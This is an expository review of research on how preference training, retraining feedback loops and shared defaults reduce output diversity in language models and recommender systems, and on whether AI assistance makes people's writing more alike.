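Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text to unusual text of the same quality, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this on psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and find statements more believable when they are easy to process. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. For a single prompt, and without a noise term that is the same for every answer, their reward is

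$$r(y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r_{\text{true}}(y)$$

where *r*_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Typicality bias gives the more typical of two equally good answers a higher reward, so optimization raises the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy to the power 1 + α/β instead of preserving it. A 60:40 split becomes 69:31 if α equals β, and 88:12 if α is four times β.

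To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and checked whether the more typical answer had been rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35 to 0.39, close to the 0.405 that a 60% majority produces.

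The regression that produced 0.57 used the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), but the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so 0.57 cannot go straight into the exponent. For 200-token answers, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. At β = 0.1, that makes the exponent 1.03, rather than the 6.7 that 0.57 would give. The reward gap is a safer guide to the size of the effect.

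Some of that gap may also reflect real quality. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and a base model may assign that one a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets and found that the winning answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. But they did not match these pairs for quality, and GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one dataset, so this is weaker evidence about human raters.

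The reward model can add its own biases, since developers usually build it from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two model families, Llama and Gemma. The two groups score words related to agency and communion (roughly, personal achievement and connection with others) differently, and the underlying models' word probabilities differ in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. Style explained only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for some reward models.

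Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of collapse, but their results suggest it explains only part of the loss of diversity. They measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each training stage, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT uses no preference judgments, so bias in those judgments can't explain the first, larger drop. It could explain the second, but they report no direct test, which would compare a model trained on ordinary preference data with one trained on data with the bias removed.

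If typicality bias is real, collecting more judgments of the same kind won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about preference data, while its own experiments show that SFT can leave a model either less or more varied than the text it imitates.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each. If training has concentrated a model's answers on one coffee joke, repeated requests for a joke mostly return that one, but even the most likely reply to a request for five jokes contains five. Asking for probabilities is supposed to help further by having the model estimate how common each answer was in its pretraining data. When asked about US states, Claude 4 Sonnet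 gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, whereas models asked repeatedly for one state mostly named California and Texas.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompting, measured by embeddings. For Tülu 3 after DPO, it raised the diversity of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, which is two thirds of the base model's level. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

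| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, most of it came from adding probabilities.

A later study casts doubt on whether the probabilities help. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and counted only answers that nearly matched or exceeded the usual quality. Plain lists often beat Verbalized Sampling and every other existing method they tried. They suggest their results may differ from the earlier ones because they tuned the length of the lists and drew up to 512 answers per prompt. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did not ask for probabilities,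 and found that requesting all valid answers at once gave a more varied set than requesting one or two at a time.

The probabilities may be more useful for estimating how a population would answer. *CogGym* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on psychology experiments. On text tasks, the median divergence from the real human distribution was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution of responses and 0.29 when researchers sampled its own answers ten times. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), one request for a distribution of travel destinations produced about 35 destinations, while 300 requests for a single choice produced only two different ones. Neither comparison includes a plain list without probabilities, so neither isolates the effect of asking for them.

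The success of these prompts shows that the model can still produce many of the answers it rarely gives by default. It is not evidence for typicality bias, because a list would help regardless of what caused the narrowing. The prompt also does not recover all the lost variety, since *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports a further gain from using the same prompt and replacing some of a trained model's layers with those of its base model.

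The method also takes more computation, since the model has to write several answers, and smaller models sometimes write worse ones. Someone who wants a single story still needs a way to choose from the list. Geng and colleagues' own method has the model list options for each decision about an answer, such as a story's setting, and picks one with a random number generator. When they had Claude Opus 4.8 choose instead, it favored options near the middle of its lists, and diversity on everyday requests fell by half.

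### When people can see what is popular

A rater comparing two answers doesn't normally know how many other people liked each one. Shops and streaming services often display this information, and it can influence what people choose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this by letting visitors to a website for teenagers listen to and download songs by unknown bands for free. Downloads were more unequal when participants could see which songs others had downloaded. According to *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016), popularity reinforced itself for all but the best and worst songs. In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts started with the better songs at the bottom of the list, and over time the songs tended to return to their true ranks.

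Godinho de Matos and colleagues ran an experiment with paid film rentals. For 24 weeks from July 2012, a telecommunications company added a menu of its most popular films to its video-on-demand service. It randomly moved some films up or down the menu and changed the displayed number of likes to match their new positions. In that time, 22,043 users rented films from the menu, at $1.30 to $5.20 per film.

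Moving a film up one place raised its weekly sales by 4%. But promoted films sold 15.9% less than films that had reached the same position on their own, and demoted films sold 27.7% more. New likes then returned the films to their original positions fairly quickly. The effect per place was 84% smaller for the best-known quarter of films, measured by votes on IMDb. The researchers tentatively suggest that customers knew more about these films from other sources than the earlier participants knew about obscure songs.

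Part of the 4% probably comes from visibility, since films near the front of a menu are easier to find and only premium subscribers saw the number of likes. The experiment tested changes to individual films, not whether the menu as a whole concentrated sales. It shows that a misleading popularity ranking can correct itself, but not that popularity rankings have no lasting effect on a market.

This kind of correction depends on people who know better adding their own judgments. It doesn't work for typicality bias, because raters can recognize familiar text without seeing what others chose. If they all independently favor it, averaging their judgments removes the noise but leaves the bias. By contrast, the bias that sparse data causes in recommenders shrinks as the system learns more about obscure items.

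| Source of the advantage | What the person choosing sees | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority taste | Two answers | A more precise estimate of the same average |
| Typicality bias | Two answers | A more precise estimate that includes the bias |
| Thin data on obscure items | Items without popularity counts | A smaller advantage, if the data cover obscure items |
| Social influence | Items with ranks or counts | Sometimes a smaller advantage, if people know the items from elsewhere |

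Customers presumably like familiar things too, so a recommender's log may contain something like typicality bias. But when someone replays a familiar song, a personalized recommender mainly changes what that listener hears next, whereas a rater's liking for familiar text changes the answers everyone else gets.

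## Retraining on data the system has shaped

A single round of training can give an item or answer an unfair advantage. Retraining may then enlarge that advantage, because the new data include choices the system has influenced. If people choose an item partly because a recommender listed it, their recorded choices are an inflated measure of how much they like it, and the retrained recommender favors it more.

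Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, work out how much one turn of this cycle changes the data. Suppose the log holds *D* choices and the engineers add *K* new ones, which are more popular on average by an amount θ. The average popularity of the log then rises by

$$\frac{K\,\theta}{D+K}$$

With a million old choices and 10,000 new ones, the average moves by about 1% of θ. If the engineers trained only on the new choices, it would move by all of θ. So the speed of the loop depends heavily on how much old data the engineers keep, and the same is true of language models.

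The field experiments that compared recommenders lasted about two months at most, so the evidence on longer loops comes from simulations.

### One round of training against many

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each picked one new item at every step, while ten more items joined the catalogue. The users had a good idea of what they would enjoy, but they favored items near the top of the list, choosing the tenth over the first only if they expected to like it more than six times as much.

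Six recommenders served these users. Four were realistic: a bestseller list, matrix factorization, a content-based system and one that used the users' social networks. The fifth ranked items at random, and the sixth was an ideal system with exact information about how much each user would enjoy each item. People with similar tastes choose some of the same items even under ideal recommendations, so the researchers used the ideal system as the baseline. They paired each user with the most similar other user and checked whether the two had more items in common than under the ideal system.

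Systems trained only once made users slightly too similar at first, but similarity then drifted back to the ideal level. With retraining at every step, every system except the random one pushed similarity above the ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in users' enjoyment of their choices. Users who enjoyed their choices least had generally become most like their nearest neighbor. Similarity and concentration did not always go together, though. Matrix factorization and the content-based system made users about equally alike, but matrix factorization spread consumption less evenly across items.

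This is the clearest comparison of one round of training with many, but the two cases differ in more than retraining. The single round came after 50 steps without recommendations, while the repeated training began after only ten, so users in the second case spent far more of their time with recommendations. The system trained once also couldn't recommend items added to the catalogue later, and users never picked the same item twice, so its influence may have faded because its best suggestions ran out. A better test would retrain both systems equally often, one on choices its recommendations had shaped and the other on choices people made without recommendations.

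Chaney and colleagues came closest to that test when they reweighted the data, which can correct for the recommender's influence on what users chose. In the repeated case, reweighting could both make users less alike and raise their enjoyment. If that holds up, the shaped data are part of the problem. But the result was preliminary, and they left a full study for later.

### Users with minority tastes

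Mansoury and colleagues retrained three recommenders over 20 rounds, starting from a million film ratings from the website MovieLens. The three were a bestseller list, a method that looks for similar users, and Bayesian Personalized Ranking. Over the rounds, all three recommended more popular films on average and covered less of the catalogue.

The mix of genres in women's profiles changed more than the mix in men's, and it moved towards the mix of the whole population, which men dominated. By the end, the two groups' profiles were much more alike. Mansoury and colleagues point out that this is a change in the system's records, not in anyone's taste. The records still matter because they are all the system uses to make its next recommendations.

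The simulated users chose films only by their place in the list, so a woman who disliked action films would accept one as readily as anyone else. The simulation therefore had some convergence built in. The difference between women and men is more informative, but profile length may explain part of it. The women had rated 144 films on average and the men 174, so adding the same number of films changes a woman's profile more. A small group whose members had long histories might drift less.

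### Twenty-four simulated months

Barlacchi and colleagues used more realistic data, namely purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from the music site Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, retraining them every month. They also varied the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

The new paper follows each group of users through time and finds that individual diversity falls month after month at every adoption rate. Heavy use of recommendations gives people a more varied start but does not stop the decline. When adoption rates are compared only at the end of the simulation, recommendations seem to broaden individual consumption, especially on Last.fm. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the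 same team, reported such a broadening for Amazon.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline in diversity to the feedback loop. But diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody was following recommendations, so the recommender alone can't explain the decline. The simulated users' behavior is a likely cause. When they chose independently, 40% of their options came from their own past choices and another 40% from currently popular items, so habits would reinforce themselves without an algorithm. Real people may well behave like this, but then the decline would reflect habit, and the recommender's contribution would be the difference in diversity between adoption rates.

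How much recommendations reduce collective diversity depends on the data. On Amazon, the Gini coefficient of total sales under one recommender was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Under three of the recommenders, the overlap between users more than doubled. On Last.fm, the collective Gini coefficient changed little, and overlap rose by 15% at most. Many of the extra plays went to music that listeners already knew. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests that the loop approaches a limit. Since every recommender was retrained monthly, these figures combine the immediate effect of recommendations with any effect of retraining.

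A loop could also change what people want. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models users whose interests respond to what they see, and concludes that a perfectly accurate recommender often drives those interests to an extreme fastest. Constant random exploration and a steadily growing catalogue slowed this the most. This result is compatible with Netflix's experiment, in which better algorithms spread viewing over more titles, because the theory is about how extreme one person's interests become. A platform could spread its viewing evenly over thousands of titles while each viewer watched more and more of a single genre.

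### How a language model could learn from its own output

Language models can shape the data used to train later models in several ways. Developers can collect preference pairs from an earlier version of the model, or use a language model as the judge. They can pretrain on web text that models helped to write. The people whose judgments they collect may also have changed their views after talking to a model.

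Image generators can learn users' preferences from earlier generators' outputs without any deliberate preference training. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges a favorite. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove that training on people's picks amounts to preference optimization. If users choose among very many samples and each new model learns only from the picks, *t* rounds of retraining have the same result as RLHF applied to the original model with β = 1/*t*.

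Suppose, as before, that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A model that starts from an even split gives A 60% of the time after one round and 98.3% after ten. Weak optimization therefore adds up over repeated rounds, even if nobody chooses strong optimization. The process is slower when people choose from fewer samples. With only two, A's share is 55% after one round and takes 19 rounds to reach 98.3%.

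The same arithmetic applies to repeated RLHF or DPO when developers make each finished model the reference policy for the next round. If the reward doesn't change, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1. If developers keep the original reference in every round, the rounds don't add up this way. Judging how strongly a model was optimized therefore requires knowing both β and the reference policy used in each round.

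Small biases in a judge add up too. If a judge scores one kind of answer 0.05 too high, a single round at β = 1 moves an even split to about 51 to 49, which few people would notice. After 20 rounds with the same judge and a moving reference, the split is 73 to 27. Changing the judge between rounds would help only if the new judge had a different bias.

Ferbach and colleagues showed something similar with an image generator trained on ten kinds of picture, such as airplanes and cats. In each round they favored the pictures that an image classifier recognized with the most confidence. This criterion did not explicitly favor any subject, but the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others, and the shares of the ten kinds became more and more unequal. A language model that judges text could have the same effect, for instance if some styles are easier for it to assess, though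 the image classifier is only an analogy.

### Model collapse and original data

The best-known warning about retraining is about model collapse, the degradation that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 in models trained on the output of earlier models. It can happen even if nobody prefers one answer to another. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and its successor learns from 100 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that the rare answer is missing from those 100, in which case the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Even if every model copies its training data perfectly, the rare answer eventually disappears in 99 out of 100 such chains of models and displaces every other answer in the remaining one.

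The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining can stay stable when each round mixes real and generated data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued for accumulating both. In the example, the original data would keep reintroducing the rare answer. Ferbach and colleagues extended the argument to generated data that people have selected. In their experiment, when real photographs made up two thirds of each round's training data, the ten kinds of picture stayed roughly equal in number and the average classifier score still rose.

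Including original data in every round limits the drift but does not remove it. The next table gives the share at which A settles when a fixed proportion of each round's data is original. It uses the 60% majority again, with people choosing among many samples and original data that are half A and half B.

| Original data in each round | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 87% |
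| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 51% |

Even a tenth of original data prevents complete collapse, but B still falls from half of all answers to 13%. Original data also protect less well when some of the selection is deliberately skewed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator in that case.

Developers also have to know which data are original. Old archives are safe in this respect but contain nothing about recent events. Newer web text is harder to sort, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they tried to collect human answers online.

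### Users whose views shift

All of these calculations assume that people's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them move a little towards the model's average output after each round. In theory, any answer with a large enough head start can then win, because people come to prefer what they keep seeing, whereas with fixed preferences the answer people like best takes over.

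Wei and colleagues tested this on an image generator with the same ten kinds of picture. When simulated users initially preferred airplanes and the model trained only on selected output, airplanes rose from about 10% of its pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90% of the training data were real photographs, the shares stayed nearly equal with either initial preference. In a separate test with half real data and an initial preference for airplanes, four kinds of picture that users did not favor fell to between 6% and 8% each.

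The experiment provides less evidence about shifting tastes than its design suggests. The users strongly preferred one kind of picture from the outset, and their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so fixed preferences would probably have given much the same result. Wei and colleagues also found that changing the speed of the drift made little difference. With the experiment's settings, their proof that original data lead to a single stable result applies only if less than one part in ten billion of the training data comes from the model. It therefore does not cover the stability at 10%, which is an empirical finding.

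In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that a feedback loop between people and language models could entrench false beliefs across a whole population. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real conversations, which differ greatly in what they can show.

In the mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one language model try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements. The language model learns what everyone believes and combines it, and everyone then updates on the language model's estimate. The mistake is that people treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. Their evidence therefore gets counted again in every cycle. If λ₁ is the weight that the language model gives to each person's stated belief and λ₂ is the weight that people give to the language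 model's, then the group fails to reach the truth whenever

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which old evidence grows in one full cycle. If this factor is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they never correct early errors. If it is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 push the factor above 1.

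Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, but it depends on the language model becoming more certain with every person it learns from. If the model averaged people's beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the left side would equal λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if people gave the model's estimate more weight than its stated certainty justified. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error. The group's final estimate is certain to miss the exact value, but possibly by very little.

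In the simulation, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and sent back a summary. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that trust in a shared summary can be enough to make simulated opinions converge. It is weak evidence about people, because one language model produced every opinion, the instructions told each character how much to trust the authority, and no character encountered new facts.

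The real conversations come from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 chats between people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on those related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the researchers' main measure, the trend bent downward at all three points when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Results for the most active users went in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

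A change in the trend when the site switches to a new model version is compatible with a feedback loop, since newer versions had learned from newer human data. But a new version can also change who uses the site and for what, which would change the mix of topics even if nobody's opinions moved. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and propose randomized experiments. To establish a loop, such experiments would have to show that the model changed people's views and that the next model learned the changed views from them.

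### Diversity loss without a loop

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, recommenders made users too similar in a lasting way only after repeated training. Language models can lose diversity without that repetition. Olmo 3 lost most of its base model's diversity in its first round of SFT, without learning from its own output. Other language models had written the example answers for that round, so the loss may partly reflect narrowness inherited from them.

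A language model loses diversity the first time it goes through SFT, so narrow outputs are not evidence of a feedback loop. A loop could still reduce diversity further with each generation, and it could help explain why models from different companies have slowly become more alike. A developer could test this by training several generations with the same recipe, with and without data from the previous generation, and comparing how fast diversity falls. Keeping original data in the mix can slow a loop, but it won't restore the diversity lost in that first round.

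### Language models as recommenders

The two kinds of loop combine when a language model makes the recommendations. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024) compared a simple film recommender built on a language model with traditional systems, measuring popularity bias by whether the recommended films were more popular than those each user had watched before. The language model showed less of this bias than the traditional systems, even without instructions to avoid hits. One might have expected it to favor hits, because its training text covers famous films far more than obscure ones. The comparison did not include a retraining loop.

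In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how retraining affected two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, and two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. A generative recommender represents each product as a short sequence of codes, from broad to specific, and generates the sequence one code at a time, much as a language model generates words. OneRec is built on a large language model. In each of 15 cycles, every recommender showed each simulated user five products, the user chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices.

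Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally cause less narrowing than traditional ones. The overlap between users' lists for office products fits this conclusion. It ended at 0.22 and 0.14 for the traditional systems and at 0.11 and 0.06 for the generative ones. The results for toys and games are more mixed.

| Recommender | Gini coefficient of exposure, cycle 1 | Gini coefficient of exposure, cycle 15 | Overlap between users' lists, cycle 15 |
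|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.598 | 0.907 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.569 | 0.760 | 0.037 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.014 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.903 | 0.916 | 0.057 |

OneRec's exposure barely became more concentrated over the 15 cycles, but this is not a sign of diversity, because it was already about as concentrated in the first cycle as SASRec's was in the last. The traditional systems became concentrated through the loop, while the generative ones started out that way, which resembles the more general difference between recommenders and language models.

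The codes also show narrowing that a count of products can miss. For office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. The final, most specific codes stayed much more varied, so users still saw different products, but from fewer broad parts of the catalogue. Larger models narrowed less. On toys and games, the largest version of OneRec, with 3 billion parameters, still used 129 of its 256 possible first codes at the end, compared with 63 for the version with half a billion.

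Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and a single small language model played every user, so the users may have been more alike than real shoppers. They also trained OneRec with SFT alone, without reinforcement learning, so that differences between the systems would not come from different training objectives. This makes the comparison fairer, but the study does not show what happens when developers repeatedly optimize a generative recommender for clicks and retrain it on the clicks it receives.

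## One model for many users: defaults, steering and effects on people's writing

A music service keeps a profile of each listener and recommends different songs to each, but a language model usually draws its answers to the same request from the same distribution for every user, because the developer trained one policy on everyone's pooled judgments. Qiu and colleagues point to this difference when they compare language models with recommenders. Some researchers suspect that personalized recommendations drive groups apart, whereas a shared model could pull a whole population towards the same views. Qiu and colleagues expect that personalizing the model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

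A shared model that knows nothing about the user works like a bestseller list for each prompt. But a narrow default doesn't necessarily mean the alternatives are gone, because a user can change a model's answer much more easily than a bestseller list. Someone can mention being vegan before asking for a recipe, a company can add standing instructions, and some assistants store information about the user from earlier conversations. A model also doesn't have to choose from a catalogue. It can write a detective story set in the user's own village on request, while a bookshop can sell one only if someone has already written it.

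Entropy separates two sources of variety. Let *Y* be the answer to a request and *C* everything specific to the user that the model sees, such as their instructions or stored memories. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid C) + I(Y;C)$$

The left side is the variety over all users. The first term on the right is the variety one user would get by repeating the request in the same context. The second term, called mutual information, is the variety that comes from differences between users' contexts. If a recommender always shows each person their favorite item, all of its variety is of the second kind. Researchers who sample a fixed prompt many times measure only the first kind.

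How much the second kind adds depends on what users tell the model and how well it responds. Suppose 40% of users want answer B, but the model gives A by default. If a quarter of those users ask for B and the model always complies, B makes up 10% of all answers. If the model complies only half the time, B's share is 5%. A good recommender infers what people want from their past choices, so it could show B to the full 40%, including users who can't ask for B because they have never heard of it.

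### Default collapse and steerability loss

Dierking and colleagues narrowed models' defaults by training them on one side of everyday dilemmas, and also tested whether such models can still give a different answer if asked. They call it default collapse when a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss when the model becomes worse at taking another perspective on request.

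Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions grouped into six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to favor one side and another copy to favor the other, which gave 12 runs per model and training setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

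They then tested the models on questions left out of training. To test steerability, they described one side and told the model to answer from that side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides. In a separate recognition test, they described a side and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1.

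| Share of unseen questions on which the model | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

A model can lose variety in its default answers and still be steerable. With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength (β) the researchers tried, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. Two models can therefore have equally narrow default answers but differ greatly in what a user can get from them.

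After SFT, Llama 3.1 failed the steering test on 99% of questions. In about nine out of ten of those failures, it also failed to recognize which answer expressed the requested view. In the rest, it recognized the right answer but did not give it when told to. Most failures therefore looked more like an inability to connect the instruction with the right answer than a refusal.

Training on recognition questions restored steerability after a small number of updates and mostly left the default in place. This suggests that a developer could keep a chosen default without giving up the alternatives. The result is weaker evidence that the model lost steerability because it lost recognition. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt are worded alike, so training on one may directly teach the other. The original model also passed the steering test on more questions than the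 recognition test, and on at least 12% of questions it followed both instructions without recognizing both answers, so recognition can't be strictly necessary for steerability.

The results also depend on whether the model chooses between two given answers or writes its own. In a free-text version, another language model rated the answers from 1 (lowest) to 7 (fully takes the requested side), with 4 as neutral. When the researchers asked for the side that training opposed, the average score fell from 6.28 before SFT to 5.12 after it. At a checkpoint late in training, the models chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction, but their free-text answers still leaned towards the requested side, with a score of 4.89.

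RLHF did more damage to free-text answers. Averaged over instructions for both sides, the final scores ranged from about 4.3 to 5.5, and in some settings the judge rejected about a third of the answers as malformed. The scores depended more on training length than on β, so some of the drop may reflect general damage from training on multiple-choice questions rather than the loss of a particular view.

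The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of real assistants combine many goals and values. The figures show what consistent training in one direction can do, but they don't measure how steerable commercial assistants are.

Some of the RLHF runs were closer to ordinary preference data because the researchers reversed the labels on some training questions. At β = 0.001, a model whose labels favored one side on 75% of questions chose that side by default on 93% of unseen questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. A model trained on a 55:45 split chose the majority side on 70%. So a modest majority in the data became a larger majority in the answers. Each question still had only one label, so these runs tested disagreement across questions, not between people judging the same question.

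### Whether people's writing becomes more alike

The outcome that matters for a recommender is what people watch or buy, and the closest counterpart for a language model is what people write with its help. Writers can ignore or edit a suggestion, so similar suggestions don't necessarily produce similar texts.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared a base model, GPT-3, with InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback. They hired 38 experienced writers to write short opinion essays. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3's suggestions and one with InstructGPT's. The study produced 100 essays per condition on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school.

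The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model, and the models wrote about a third of each assisted essay. To compare the essays' content, the researchers had another language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped. Average similarity was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The researchers also grouped similar key points. At one of the grouping thresholds they tried, 94% of the points were unique in the unassisted essays, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT.

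InstructGPT seems to have caused the difference. Its five suggestions at any point in an essay resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, and the key points it contributed were more alike across essays. The writers' own key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. This is the most direct evidence that a post-trained model's narrower output makes people's work more alike. But InstructGPT had also gone through SFT, so the comparison can't separate the effect of preference optimization from that of the rest of post-training. The effect was also small, an 8% rise in similarity, even though writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay.

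Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar pattern when the model supplied only a starting idea. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group had no help, a second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five such ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

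| | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating, compared with no help | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating, compared with no help | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The increases were roughly a tenth of the range of the unassisted stories' similarity scores, which was only about eight points. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained most in quality, while high scorers gained little. Each writer had a reason to use the tool, but the group's stories became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off. Offering more ideas hardly reduced the similarity, perhaps because one model wrote all of them and writers requested only about 2.5 on average.

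There is also some evidence that models are less varied than people on creative tasks. The studies of similar answers across models in *Artificial Hivemind* had no human comparison. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) provides one for the Alternate Uses Task, the creativity test about everyday objects. Individual answers from language models scored slightly higher for creativity than people's, but answers from different models varied much less than answers from different people, even after the researchers controlled for length and phrasing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as GPT-4's essays. Both comparisons are between people and models working alone. People who use a model add their own ideas, which may be why the effects on assisted writing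 are smaller.

### When assistance does not homogenize

Several experiments found no increase in similarity, or found one only under certain conditions. How much of the creative work people leave to the model seems to matter. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), participants wrote a story without AI on the first day and used one of several ways of working with AI on the second. The similarity of the stories' genres was 0.532 without AI and rose to about 0.59 when people merely approved the model's work. It did not rise significantly when people helped with the ideas and outline (0.533 in one such condition and 0.527 in another). These estimates are precise enough to rule out a large change in genre similarity, but stories in the same genre can have similar or very different plots, so the result doesn't show that the ideas stayed equally varied.

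A model can also help by asking questions instead of supplying ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants who worked with such a model had more varied ideas afterwards than before. When the model made suggestions instead, it narrowed the range of ideas in the first experiment but not in a follow-up. These mixed results from the same team are a good reason not to generalize from any single task.

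Developers can also vary the suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots from ten AI personas, each with a different prompt. The varied plots reduced convergence between writers. The paper attributes the original effect to giving everyone the same setup rather than a fixed limit of the model. This fits the evidence that a model's default output is narrower than the range it can produce. However, someone has to write the different prompts and distribute them among users.

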